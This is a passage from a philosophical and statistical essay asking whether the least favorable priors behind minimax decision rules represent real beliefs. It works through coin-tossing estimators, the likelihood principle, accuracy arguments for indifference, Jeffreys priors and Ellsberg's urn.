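In the example she would treat 54 percent of the population, or 46 percent if one outcome had gone the other way. The gradual rule has a higher average regret in some cases. If the true effect is 1, for instance, its average regret is 0.21, compared with 0.16 for the threshold rule. But the threshold rule has a 16 percent chance of the largest possible regret, while the gradual rule has only a 1.4 percent chance of coming close to it.

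A planner's rule can become gradual without a change in beliefs. A Bayesian who switched to squared regret would usually adopt a gradual rule too, while keeping the same prior. The minimax planner's prior, however, does change. Kitagawa and colleagues show that under squared regret a least favorable prior puts equal probability on just two effects, +1.23 and −1.23. The 2.46 in the formula is twice 1.23, and the treated fraction is the probability, given the estimate, that the treatment helps.

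Under ordinary regret, a least favorable prior also consists of two equal and opposite effects, but of a different size. The average regret of the threshold rule is the size of the effect times the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign. This product is greatest for an effect of about 0.75, so by the theorem on least favorable priors the two effects are +0.75 and −0.75. If the planner had believed this prior and then switched to squared regret, she would have treated 82 percent of people after an estimate of 1, whereas the minimax rule for squared regret treats 92 percent. The difference comes from a change of opinion about the treatment that nothing in the trial justified.

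### Changing only the available actions

In the two-group example the model could output any number. Suppose the trainer now allows it to output only 0 or 1, though it may choose between them at random. Always outputting 0 has a risk of 0.1 in group A and 1.3 in group B, and always outputting 1 has a risk of 1.1 in A and 0.3 in B. If the model outputs 1 with probability r, the risks are

risk in group A = 0.1 + r

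risk in group B = 1.3 − r

These are equal at r = 0.6, where both are 0.7.

To match this lottery, a prior must make the two outputs equally good on average. With weight w on group B, the average loss is 0.1 + 1.2w for outputting 0 and 1.1 − 0.8w for outputting 1, and these are equal at w = 0.5. The least favorable weight has moved from 0.6 to 0.5, although the loss, the groups and the noise in their labels have not changed. An observer who took the frequency of the output 1 for the model's probability of group B would get 0.6, which no longer matches even the as-if prior of 0.5.

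Savage criticized minimax regret for this kind of dependence, because adding an option could reverse a choice between two existing ones. Here the same dependence supports the view that the prior is only a by-product of the problem. If the weight depends on which outputs the engineers have allowed, it is hard to see the weight as an estimate of how common group B is.

### Changing only the planned number of tosses

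In the treatment example, the two effects in the least favorable prior are fixed multiples of the trial's standard error. A trial with four times as many patients has half the standard error, so the two effects are half as large. A planner who believed the prior would have to think the treatment was weaker because she had money for a bigger trial.

The standard example of this dependence on sample size is the coin of unknown bias θ. A statistician sees X heads in n tosses and estimates θ under squared-error loss. The *Beta distributions* are a convenient family of priors for a number between 0 and 1. The distribution Beta(a, a) is symmetric around 1/2, and a statistician who starts from it estimates

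(X + a) / (n + 2a).

This is the frequency of heads she would get by adding 2a imaginary tosses to the real ones, half of them heads.

Hoff finds the minimax estimate by looking for a prior that gives the estimate the same risk at every θ. The risk is the variance of the estimate plus the squared distance between its average and θ, which comes to

[nθ(1 − θ) + 4a²(1/2 − θ)²] / (n + 2a)².

Since (1/2 − θ)² equals 1/4 − θ(1 − θ), the numerator simplifies to

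a² + (n − 4a²) θ(1 − θ).

The second term disappears when 4a² = n, that is, when a = √n/2. The estimate then becomes

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n),

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) whatever the bias is. It is Bayes-optimal and its largest risk equals its average risk, so by the theorem it is minimax and Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is least favorable.

The number of imaginary tosses is √n, so it grows with the number of real tosses she plans. The last column of the table shows what each prior would imply if the first four tosses all landed heads.

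| Planned tosses | Least favorable prior | Imaginary tosses | Prior probability that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6 | As-if estimate after four heads in four tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), which is uniform | 2 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 10 | 47% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 100 | 96% | 0.52 |

For someone who planned only four tosses, 0.83 is the minimax estimate. Someone who planned a hundred has no minimax estimate until she has finished all of them. The 0.64 is the estimate she would have to make after four tosses if she believed the prior that matches her minimax rule.

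The worst-case prior on a coin's chance of heads narrows around 1/2 as the planned sample grows. The reason is technical, since planning to collect more data makes nobody more confident that a coin is nearly fair. The frequency of heads varies most from sample to sample when the coin is fair, so the chance of heads is hardest to estimate near 1/2. With more data, the prior has to be concentrated more tightly there to have any effect on the statistician's estimate.

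Whether the least favorable prior varies with the sample size depends on the loss. Hoff considers dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which penalizes a given error more when the coin is heavily biased. The risk of the plain frequency X/n was θ(1 − θ)/n, so it is now 1/n at every bias. The plain frequency is also Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior under the new loss, so it is minimax, and the uniform prior is least favorable for every n. For a statistician who has planned 100 tosses, the change of loss alone moves the least favorable prior from Beta(5, 5) to the uniform.

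Changing the question can have a stranger effect on the prior. Suppose she tosses each of two coins fifty times. If she wants to estimate both biases and her loss is the sum of the two squared errors, independent priors of about Beta(3.5, 3.5) are least favorable. If she wants only the difference between the biases, Hoff derives a least favorable prior under which one bias has the distribution Beta(5, 5) and the two biases add up to exactly 1. The matching rule multiplies the observed difference in frequencies by 10/11. Its risk depends only on the sum of the two biases and is greatest when that sum is 1, so the least favorable prior puts all its probability there. A person who believed this prior would be certain, before tossing either coin, that one was biased toward tails by exactly as much as the other was biased toward heads.

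### The likelihood principle and stopping rules

Many Bayesians object to the role of the planned sample size on more general grounds. The *likelihood* of a state is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. For four heads in four tosses, the likelihood of a bias θ is θ⁴. According to the *likelihood principle*, the likelihoods of the states, up to a constant factor, contain all the information the data give about the state. The statistician Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that this principle is equivalent to two others combined (Giang and Shenoy 2002, *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities*). Under the principle of *sufficiency*, a summary is enough if it keeps all the information in the data about the state, as the number of heads does here. Under the principle of *conditionality*, only the actual observation matters to the analysis,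 not the observations that might have been made.

A Bayesian with a fixed prior obeys the likelihood principle because she multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to one, which cancels any constant factor. For the same reason, she can ignore the *stopping rule*, which determines when an experimenter stops collecting data, if it depends only on the tosses seen so far. Such a rule multiplies the likelihood by the same factor at every possible bias of the coin.

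A minimax statistician has to take the stopping rule into account, because risk is an average over all the results an experiment might produce. Suppose one statistician planned four tosses of a coin and another planned a hundred but had to leave when a fire alarm rang after the fourth. Both saw four heads, so their likelihoods are the same. If each believed the prior that matched her plan, the first would estimate the probability of heads as 0.83 and the second as 0.64. The second could switch to a rule designed for four tosses, but she would then be changing her prior because of a fire alarm, which is not evidence about the coin.

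The conflict also arises without interruptions. Suppose a laboratory draws lots to decide whether the statistician gets 4 tosses or 100, with equal chances, and she works out a single minimax plan in advance. The same method as before gives a constant risk with about 2.1 imaginary tosses, which she adds whichever number she gets. If she gets 100 tosses and sees 90 heads, she estimates 0.89. If she had known from the start that she would get 100 tosses, she would have added 10 imaginary tosses and estimated 0.86. The draw gave her no information about the coin, yet her estimate changed because of a four-toss experiment that never took place. Errors are much larger with 4 tosses than with 100, so the four-toss case largely determines how many imaginary tosses she adds.

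Giang and Shenoy make the same complaint about Wald's method, using the example of a maker of travel clocks. A returned clock is either dirty and needs cleaning, which costs the maker 20 cents, or damaged and needs new works, which cost him 50 cents. If he cleans a damaged clock, he still has to replace the works, and pays 70 cents in total. Customers report a symptom, and 70 percent of damaged clocks have stopped completely, compared with 10 percent of dirty ones. The minimax rule is to replace the works of every clock, whatever the symptom. This always costs 50 cents, while any rule that sometimes calls for cleaning costs more on average when the clock is damaged.

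This rule is Bayes-optimal if the probability that a clock is only dirty is at most 0.118, and every prior in that range is least favorable. If the maker judges by regret instead, and may randomize, the least favorable probability becomes 0.25 and the minimax rule does use the symptom. Neither calculation would change even if he had years of repair records showing that most returned clocks are only dirty.

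The authors also reject the Bayesian solution, because they think assuming a prior is often "a leap of faith". In their alternative, the maker weights each fault by how likely it makes the reported symptom, divided by the highest such likelihood for any fault. He then compares cleaning and replacing by their largest weighted outcomes instead of their averages. With the preferences they assume, he replaces the works only if the clock has stopped. Their method satisfies the likelihood principle without a prior, so one can accept the principle without being a Bayesian. But the maker must still say how he would trade money against likelihoods, and different answers could lead to different rules.

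The conflict would probably not have troubled Wald, because he was comparing plans, and he called adopting one "inductive behavior". A factory that will use the same inspection procedure on thousands of lots has good reason to ask how the procedure performs over all the samples it might draw. The likelihood principle concerns the evidence from one particular sample. A planner can violate it without making any claim about that evidence, but then she cannot also present the prior behind her plan as her opinion about the coin.

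### Many priors for the same rule

Even when the loss, the actions and the sample size are all fixed, there may be no such thing as *the* matching prior. After X heads in n tosses, the Bayesian estimate is a ratio of two averages taken over the prior:

average of θ^(X+1) (1 − θ)^(n−X), divided by the average of θ^X (1 − θ)^(n−X).

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of θ up to n + 1. As Hoff points out, the estimate therefore depends only on the first n + 1 *moments* of the prior, which are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on. Any two priors with the same first n + 1 moments give the same estimates, and if one is least favorable, so is the other.

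With a single toss, the minimax estimate is 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. The derivation above matches it to Beta(1/2, 1/2), which spreads its weight over all biases and favors extreme ones. Another matching prior gives the coin a bias of 1/4 with probability 2/3 and a bias of 1 with probability 1/3. A third gives it a bias of 3/4 with probability 2/3 and a bias of 0 with probability 1/3. All three priors have the same average of θ, 1/2, and the same average of θ², 3/8, and the estimates after one toss depend only on these two averages.

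These priors express very different opinions about the coin. The two-point prior with biases of 1/4 and 1 gives a one-in-three chance that the coin can never land tails. The one with biases of 3/4 and 0 rules that out and gives a one-in-three chance that the coin can never land heads. If the coin landed tails twice, the estimates of the bias would be 0.17 under the Beta prior, 0.25 under the first two-point prior, and 0.08 under the second. Someone who has announced only the rule for a single toss has not indicated which of these estimates she would give.

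A Bayesian can fairly answer that one choice rarely reveals a person's whole opinion. If someone takes an umbrella, we learn that she thinks rain likely enough to be worth the trouble, and we would need to see more choices to narrow down the probability she gives it. More choices narrow down a settled prior in the same way, but they don't help with the minimax statistician, because each sample size requires its own set of priors and the sets don't overlap. The estimates for n tosses fix the first n + 1 moments of the prior exactly, and every prior that matches them must have a variance of 1/(4(1 + √n)). This variance is 1/12 for four tosses and 1/44 for a hundred, so no prior can match both sets of estimates.

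### Whether incoherence is a kind of belief

A Bayesian may reply that all this shows the minimax user to be incoherent, but that incoherent people still have beliefs. A patient may think an operation more dangerous when her surgeon quotes the death rate than when he quotes the survival rate, though the two carry the same information. She still has beliefs about the risk, even though they are inconsistent. On this view, a trainer who moves from 0.6 to 0.5 when she changes her loss has changed her belief for a bad reason, which is what Lindley and Savage accused such people of doing.

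The comparison with the patient is of limited help because we have evidence, apart from her decision, that she believes the operation is dangerous. She worries, she tells her family, and she would give a worried answer if a friend asked about the risk. The trainer in the two-group example shows none of these signs. If a colleague asks how common group B is, she checks her records and says 10 percent. We can say that her credence is really 0.6 only if we assume that a person's credences are whatever probabilities reproduce her choices. That assumption gives her a new credence for every problem, as it did for the doctor with two test kits.

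Ascribing those credences to her also explains nothing. Anyone who knows the loss, the available actions and the sample size can compute her next choice without knowing any of her opinions, and knowing the prior that matched her last choice would not help. The patient's fear of the operation, by contrast, helps to predict how she will react to a new clinic or a second surgeon.

A better version of the rejoinder is that when someone makes one comprehensive plan, a single prior can cover all of it, as it did when the laboratory drew lots for the number of tosses. None of her actual choices then conflicts with that prior. The prior changes only when we ask what she *would* have done under another loss or with more tosses. Whether that matters depends on what we take a belief to be. She has credences if they are a summary of her actual choices, but not if a belief should stay the same when only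 the stakes change. The second view seems closer to what people ordinarily mean when they separate what someone believes from what she wants.

A Bayesian may also point out that a sample size is sometimes informative. A laboratory might pay for 10,000 tosses because it already suspects that the coin is very slightly unfair, which would make a prior concentrated near 1/2 sensible. But the minimax formula gives the same prior if the budget determined the number of tosses. Some Bayesians also cannot consistently make the charge of incoherence, because they recommend default priors that depend on the experiment too.

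The by-product argument is much weaker against the claim of accountability. Savage's calculation for 100,000 tosses showed that a minimax estimate beats the plain frequency only if the coin is nearly fair. A statistician who uses the minimax estimate for 10,000 tosses therefore has to explain why she accepted that limitation, even if she can truthfully say that she never believed the coin was nearly fair and that Beta(50, 50) came out of a formula.

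## The case that the least favorable prior is what an ignorant agent should believe

The by-product argument assumes that a person forms an opinion before she chooses a rule. But someone may have no evidence about a question and no opinion on it. Some philosophers think she should then choose her credences the way a minimax statistician chooses a rule, by finding the ones whose worst case is least bad. They accept that the least favorable prior comes out of a calculation, and they think this is why an ignorant person should believe it.

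On this view, an ignorant agent ought to adopt the least favorable prior as her beliefs. She adopts it deliberately, so the view does not need the disputed premise that a person's credences are whatever probabilities reproduce her choices.

### One ball in a bag

A bag contains one ball, and someone who knows nothing else about it has to settle on a credence x that the ball is red. She wants to be accurate, and she measures her inaccuracy by the squared distance between her credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0:

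inaccuracy if the ball is red = (1 − x)²

inaccuracy if it is not red = x²

A credence of 0.7 has an inaccuracy of 0.09 if the ball is red and 0.49 if it is not. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 either way. Any other credence has an inaccuracy above 0.25 in one of the two cases, so 0.5 has the lowest worst-case inaccuracy.

Suppose Nature makes the ball red with probability w. The average inaccuracy is then w(1 − w) + (x − w)². The best reply is x = w, which reduces the average inaccuracy to w(1 − w). This is largest at w = 0.5, so the least favorable prior equals the minimax credence. They match because squared error is a *proper score*, a loss for stated probabilities that is lowest on average when one states one's actual credence. Log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, is also proper and also leads to 0.5.

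In this problem the rule is itself a credence, so anyone who sincerely follows it holds the least favorable prior. Two of the earlier objections also do not apply here. The available actions are always the credences from 0 to 1, so no engineer can change them. Switching to regret makes no difference, because full credence in the truth has an inaccuracy of zero in every state.

The answer of 0.5 depends on treating the two possibilities alike. A score of 1 − 3x² + 2x³ if the ball is red and 2x³ if it is not is also proper, but the credence with the best worst case is then about 0.58. If she also applies the same formula to her credence that the ball is *not* red and adds the two results, the asymmetry cancels and the best credence is again 0.5.

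### Pettigrew's argument from inaccuracy

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew extended this reasoning to any finite number of possibilities. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, Pettigrew (2022) describes his earlier argument as having the same form as other arguments from accuracy. The argument starts with conditions on how to measure inaccuracy and adds the principle that credences are irrational if some alternative has a lower worst-case inaccuracy. A theorem then shows that only equal credences satisfy this principle. The conclusion is the *principle of indifference*, which tells a person without evidence to give every possibility the same credence.

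The worst-case principle is the most doubtful step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* compares two bets. One pays £1 if the number of stars is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd, and the other pays £2 either way. Minimizing the largest loss favors the second bet, which hardly anyone would take.

A defender can answer that minimizing the largest regret favors the gamble, since someone who takes it can miss out on at most £1. She loses nothing by switching to regret, because inaccuracy and regret coincide for credences about the ball. But she still has to explain why only the worst case should count. Pettigrew himself later considered the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the best case gets a weight of 0.7, the score for the red ball is lowest at a credence of either 0.7 or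 0.3. Someone who gives the best case that weight may adopt either credence, without any evidence to choose between them. So the credence of 0.5 depends on extreme caution as well as on ignorance.

### Williamson's argument from loss

People usually have some evidence, and Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends objective Bayesianism, extends the worst-case argument to them. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013) lists the view's three requirements: credences should be probabilities, they should agree with what the evidence shows about physical chances, and they should otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence requires.

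Suppose an experiment has three possible outcomes, and a researcher knows that the first has a chance of 0.1 but not how the other two divide the remaining 0.9. If her credences are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, her expected log loss is 0.95 however the 0.9 is divided. If they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, her expected loss rises to 1.31 when all of the 0.9 belongs to the third outcome, and every other uneven split also has a worst-case loss above 0.95.

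Under log loss, the least favorable prior is also the distribution with the greatest *entropy* among those the agent's evidence allows. Entropy is the lowest expected log loss that anyone could achieve against a distribution, so it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that the two descriptions match under broad conditions. In their setup, the agent may state any probabilities, including ones that her evidence rules out, and her minimax choice under log loss still agrees with the evidence. This supports treating the result as a belief, because a device that only limited losses might have conflicted with what she knows. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether it is one. They say that their result might justify maximizing entropy for someone who already accepts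 worst-case reasoning, and they warn that such reasoning has its own problems.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, asks what kind of reason a worst case could give for a belief. The loss could be inaccuracy, as Pettigrew reads it, or the practical harm a person should expect when she gives little credence to something true. Williamson prefers the practical reading because he finds it plausible that, as far as truth is concerned, beliefs are rational if and only if they are compatible with the evidence. Someone with no evidence about a ball's color could then be certain that it is red without contradicting her evidence. If the principle of indifference forbids this, he argues, the reason must be practical.

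He gives an example of practical reasons going beyond the evidence. A cancer patient's evidence puts her chance of survival between 0.56 and 0.86, and confidence improves her odds, so it is in her interest to be as confident as the evidence allows. But minimizing worst-case log loss over the same range would give 0.56, the value closest to one half. If practical reasons may set credences, credences can change with what is at stake, and defenders of the by-product view think belief does not work that way. Williamson has a partial answer, since he intends log loss for people who do not yet know which decisions they will face and so have no particular stakes to respond to. He could avoid the difficulty by adopting the inaccuracy reading, but he would then have to give up his principle about evidence.

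### How to divide the possibilities

The person with the bag considered two possibilities, red and not red. Had she distinguished red, blue and any other color, equal credences would have given red 1/3. Caution would lead her to the same credences, because if she kept 0.5 for red and gave 0.25 to each of the others, her squared errors for a blue ball would add up to 0.875, compared with 0.667 if all three credences were equal. Her credence in red would therefore fall because she distinguished more colors, even though she had learned nothing about the ball. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva, 2019) notes that old puzzles of this kind have led philosophers widely to reject the principle of indifference as a standard of ideal rationality.

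Williamson accepts that a person's credences depend on her language, because he defines her basic possibilities as the most detailed ones she can express. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* builds these possibilities from yes-or-no sentences, which limits the dependence. If she adds "the ball is striped", each old possibility splits in two, and her credence in red stays at 1/2. But if she adds "the ball is blue" and knows that nothing is both red and blue, only three of the four combinations remain, and her credence in red falls to 1/3.

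For a series of coin tosses, how she divides the possibilities determines whether she can learn from the results. Three tosses have eight possible sequences. If she gives each a credence of 1/8, then after two heads her credence in a third is still 1/2. If she instead gives equal credence to each possible number of heads, and divides it equally among the sequences with that number, her credence in a third head rises to 3/4. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the equal credences in Pettigrew's argument rule out learning from experience. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, replies that his newer theory no longer requires such credences. But it avoids requiring them by allowing less cautious attitudes to risk, so he gives up the claim that ignorance has one correct prior.

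She might try to keep the claim by being indifferent about the coin's bias instead, but being indifferent about the bias and the tosses together causes a conflict. Suppose the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and she gives equal credence to all four combinations of a bias and the result of one toss. Then her credence in heads, given that the chance of heads is 0.9, is 1/2 rather than 0.9. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti humean chances*, argues that this conflict arises for anyone who thinks that actual frequencies can depart from the chances. Williamson avoids it by considering only people who cannot express claims about chances. If she can express them, she must be indifferent about the biases alone and let each bias fix her credences about the tosses. The states are then the biases, as in Wald's theory, and the minimax credences depend on which proper score she uses.

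### One toss under two scores

She now sees one toss of a coin of unknown bias and must form a credence that the next toss will land heads. If she minimized plain inaccuracy, she would say 1/2 whatever the toss showed, for the same reason that the person in Savage's example ignored the tosses. So she should minimize regret, which here is her expected inaccuracy minus that of someone who knew the bias.

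Tanaka (2018), in *An analytic example of latent information prior*, solves this problem for log loss. Because the problem treats heads and tails alike, she can give the same credence, d, to the second toss matching the first whichever way the first one lands. If the coin always lands on the same side, someone who knew this would have no loss, so her regret is

−log d.

If the coin is fair, the tosses match half the time, and someone who knew the bias would have a loss of log 2. Her regret is then

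−½ log d − ½ log(1 − d) − log 2.

Raising d above 1/2 lowers the regret for the one-sided coin and increases it for the fair one. The two regrets are equal when d = 4(1 − d), which gives d = 4/5. Both are then about 0.22, using natural logarithms, and no other bias has a higher regret. So her minimax credence in heads is 4/5 after a head and 1/5 after a tail.

Under squared error, the earlier formula for the coin gives minimax credences of 3/4 and 1/4 for a single toss. The table compares them with 2/3, the right credence for someone who starts with a uniform prior over biases.

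| Credence in heads after one head | Beta prior that gives it | Largest regret under log loss | Largest regret under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.223 | 0.090 |
| 3/4 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.288 | 0.063 |
| 2/3 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.405 | 0.111 |

The scores give different results because log loss more heavily penalizes a credence a little short of certainty when the coin always lands on the same side. Under log loss, a credence of 4/5 has the same regret for that coin as for a fair one, but under squared error its regret is 0.04 for the one-sided coin and 0.09 for the fair one.

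This is awkward for the view that caution determines what an ignorant person should believe. Both scores are proper, so a person who already had a prior would state the same credence under either. Someone who sets her credence by guarding against the worst case will have 0.80 or 0.75 depending on the score, though she has seen the same toss and knows nothing else about the coin.

The prior that would go with 4/5 is also stranger than the table suggests. Tanaka shows that a prior leads to the minimax credences if and only if the bias averages 1/2 and its square averages 2/5. Beta(1/3, 1/3) is one of many such priors, but it is not least favorable. By the theorem on least favorable priors, a least favorable prior can put weight only where the regret is largest, which here means on biases of 0, 1/2 and 1. It gives them probabilities of 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10.

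A person who believed this prior would think that the coin must either be exactly fair or land the same way every time. After one head and one tail she would be certain that it was fair, which is a very definite opinion for someone supposed to be ignorant. Tanaka, who was looking for a prior to represent a lack of information, concludes that this one is unsuitable for general use. A defender can say instead that she should adopt only the credence of 4/5 about the next toss and form no view about the bias. This is more sensible, but it no longer recommends believing the least favorable prior.

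### Choosing one score or allowing several beliefs

A defender might insist that only one score measures accuracy. Williamson derives log loss from four conditions. The loss must be zero for full credence in a truth, rise as that credence falls, depend only on the credence in the proposition itself, and add up across independent subjects. Squared error fails the last condition. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in each of two independent truths has a squared error of 1/4 on each, for a total of 1/2, but her credence of 1/4 that both are true has a squared error of 9/16. Log loss meets the condition, since −log(1/4) is twice −log(1/2).

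Other philosophers have started from different conditions and singled out the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two separate derivations published in 2010. So choosing one score moves the disagreement to the conditions used to derive it, and it is hard to see why someone's ignorance about a coin should settle whether losses on independent subjects add up. Pettigrew himself has recently proved that the main accuracy arguments for having probabilistic credences, and for updating them in the standard way, hold for a wider class of scores than people had assumed, so those arguments, unlike the one about the coin, do not need a single correct score.

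The alternative is *permissivism*, the view that several credences can be rational on the same evidence. One person may then hold 0.80 and another 0.75 without either being mistaken. Sophie Horowitz raises a difficulty for this view, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under a proper score, each person expects her own credence to be the most accurate, and someone at 0.80 also expects 0.79 to be more accurate than 0.75. If only the two minimax credences are rational, she must call 0.75 rational and 0.79 irrational, even though she expects 0.79 to be more accurate. She could avoid this by counting every credence in between as rational, but no worst-case calculation with either score yields 0.79.

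I think permissivism is the wrong conclusion for this view only if the view was meant to identify the one belief that ignorance requires.

A more modest defender can accept this and say that caution narrows the set of rational priors, and that a person's attitude to different errors then picks one of them. But then the person's credence partly reflects which errors she minds most, which is much the same as the by-product view of the least favorable prior.

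### Jeffreys and reference priors

Statisticians already use some priors that they compute from the experiment. The best known is due to Harold Jeffreys, and it gives more weight to values of the unknown quantity near which the data can distinguish small differences more sharply. For a fixed number of coin tosses, Jeffreys's prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the plan is to toss until the first head, his formula gives a density proportional to

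1 / (θ √(1 − θ)),

which puts more weight on small chances of heads. Suppose the first toss lands heads. Someone who planned a single toss then has a credence of 3/4 that the next will land heads, and someone who planned to stop at the first head has a credence of 2/3. They have seen the same toss, so Jeffreys's prior violates the likelihood principle too.

José Bernardo introduced *reference priors* in 1979. They are chosen to maximize the information the data are expected to provide, in the limit of many repetitions of the experiment. For a single unknown quantity, they usually agree with Jeffreys's prior. They are also closely related to least favorable priors. When someone predicts a series of coin tosses under log loss, the lowest average regret she can achieve against a prior equals the information the tosses are expected to give about the coin's bias. The least favorable prior makes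 this regret as large as possible, so it is the prior under which she has the most to learn, which is a fairly natural description of ignorance.

The connection also weakens the objection about sample size, at least for log loss. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron showed in 1994 that Jeffreys's prior gets closer to being least favorable for this problem as the series gets longer. Under squared error, the least favorable prior keeps changing with the length of the series. Jeffreys's prior for a fixed number of tosses is the same for one toss as for 10,000, and it does not change with the loss. So it depends on the problem much less than minimax priors generally do.

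Some philosophers also defend rules for belief that make the prior depend on the experiment. Jason Konek proposes choosing a prior so that the expected accuracy of one's later credences varies as little as possible with the true chances, and therefore depends as little as possible on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this prior depends on what evidence will be collected.

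These examples weaken the objection that a prior computed from the problem cannot be a belief. How someone arrived at a credence does not settle whether she holds it, and a person with no opinion could reasonably consider the experiment when choosing where to start. But the examples don't show that such a prior is a belief, because people can use a prior without believing it. Many statisticians treat Jeffreys's prior as a convention for reporting results. His prior for tossing a coin until the first head cannot be a credence before the first toss, because its total weight is infinite.

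Whether she keeps the prior after adopting it matters more. Suppose she adopts Beta(1/2, 1/2) for one toss under squared error, and the laboratory then offers her a hundred tosses. If she keeps her prior, she is treating it as a belief, but her largest regret will be 0.00245 instead of the 0.00207 possible with a minimax rule. If she switches to Beta(5, 5), she gets the lower maximum, but she has changed her opinion of the coin because of the offer.

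## The case that the choices express a set of beliefs or an aversion to risk

A statistician who wants to protect her worst case must change her prior if she is offered a hundred tosses instead of one. Economists who study cautious people have looked for something about them that stays the same from one problem to the next. Some suggest that such a person holds a set of priors and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. Others suggest that she has a single prior and a strong dislike of uncertain outcomes. Both accounts are meant to explain her choices without treating the least favorable prior as her credence.

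Economists usually score outcomes by *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is, so their worst case is the one with the lowest expected utility.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $10 if the ball has a winning color. The table gives the chance of winning each of four bets at the two extremes, when the urn has no black balls and when it has 60.

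| Winning colors | Chance with no black balls | Chance with 60 black balls | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities for the colors fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way.

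Judging each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning produces this pattern. The person assumes that the urn has no black balls when she considers a bet on black, and that it has 60 when she considers a bet on red or yellow. An observer who treated these assumptions as her beliefs would have to say that she believes both.

Savage would call her choices a mistake, because they violate the sure-thing principle. Adding yellow to both bets changes only what happens if the ball is yellow, and then both bets pay. Her defenders answer that she consistently picks the bet whose exact odds she knows, which is red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

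People also behave this way outside thought experiments. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) describes a study in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 90 pedestrians in Berkeley to price bets on the temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul. Each city had two opposite bets with a prize of $100. On average, people offered about $41 for the San Francisco pair and $25 for the Istanbul pair. Doubts that Istanbul would be warm cannot easily explain the difference, because such doubts should have raised the price of the opposite bet. But not everyone avoids unknown odds, and in some experiments people seek them out.

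### Beliefs as a set of priors

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which preferences amount to taking the worst case over a set of priors. They weakened the *independence* axiom, under which someone who prefers one act to another should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act. They required this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They added that a person who is indifferent between two acts should like a half-and-half mixture at least as much as either.

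The urn example shows why a cautious person might want such a mixture. The chance of winning a bet on black could be as low as 0, and so could the chance of winning a bet on yellow. A ticket that wins if the ball is black and a coin then lands heads, or if the ball is yellow and the coin lands tails, has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is a hedge.

These axioms, together with some standard conditions, imply that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a closed and convex set of priors, and that only one such set fits her preferences.

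This set of priors can stay fixed when the least favorable prior changes. Worst-case training over all mixtures of groups A and B uses every weight from 0 to 1. If the engineers allow only the outputs 0 and 1, the least favorable weight on B moves from 0.6 to 0.5, but the set is the same. Treating the whole set as the engineers' beliefs therefore answers the complaint that nobody's beliefs should depend on the available actions. This answer doesn't work for someone who minimizes regret, because Gilboa and Schmeidler assume a single ranking of acts, and a regret minimizer's ranking can change with the options available. Savage's customer, for example, switches from chicken to duck because the butcher has geese.

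An observer would need to see many choices to identify the trainer's set of priors. The output 0.6 fits every range of weights that includes 0.6, from the whole interval down to the single number, so an observer who sees only the model cannot tell whether the trainer had more than one prior. The observer could learn more from the trainer's bets. Someone who judged bets by the worst weight between 0 and 1 would pay nothing for a ticket worth a dollar if the next case comes from B, or for one worth a dollar if it does not.

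The trainer would probably not behave like that. She knows that B supplies 10 percent of the cases, so she would pay about ten cents for the ticket on B. If she doubts that the mixture will be the same when the model is used, she might consider a range of 5 to 30 percent plausible. Worst-case training over that range gives an output of 0.3. If she uses the whole interval anyway, she has chosen it for protection, and it doesn't represent her opinion any more than the weight of 0.6 did.

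### Whether the set itself mixes belief with caution

Ghirardato and colleagues raise a more general doubt about treating the set as a belief. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set appears only if we assume the person likes hedging, so it seems to combine what she thinks is possible with how she reacts to not knowing.

Two people betting on Ellsberg's urn illustrate the problem. Anna is sure that between 15 and 45 balls are black, and she judges every bet by its worst case. Beth thinks any number from 0 to 60 is possible, but she is less cautious and uses Hurwicz's rule, giving the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4.

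| Winning colors | Anna's value | Beth's value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 15/90 = 1/6 | 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 45/90 = 1/2 | 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2 |

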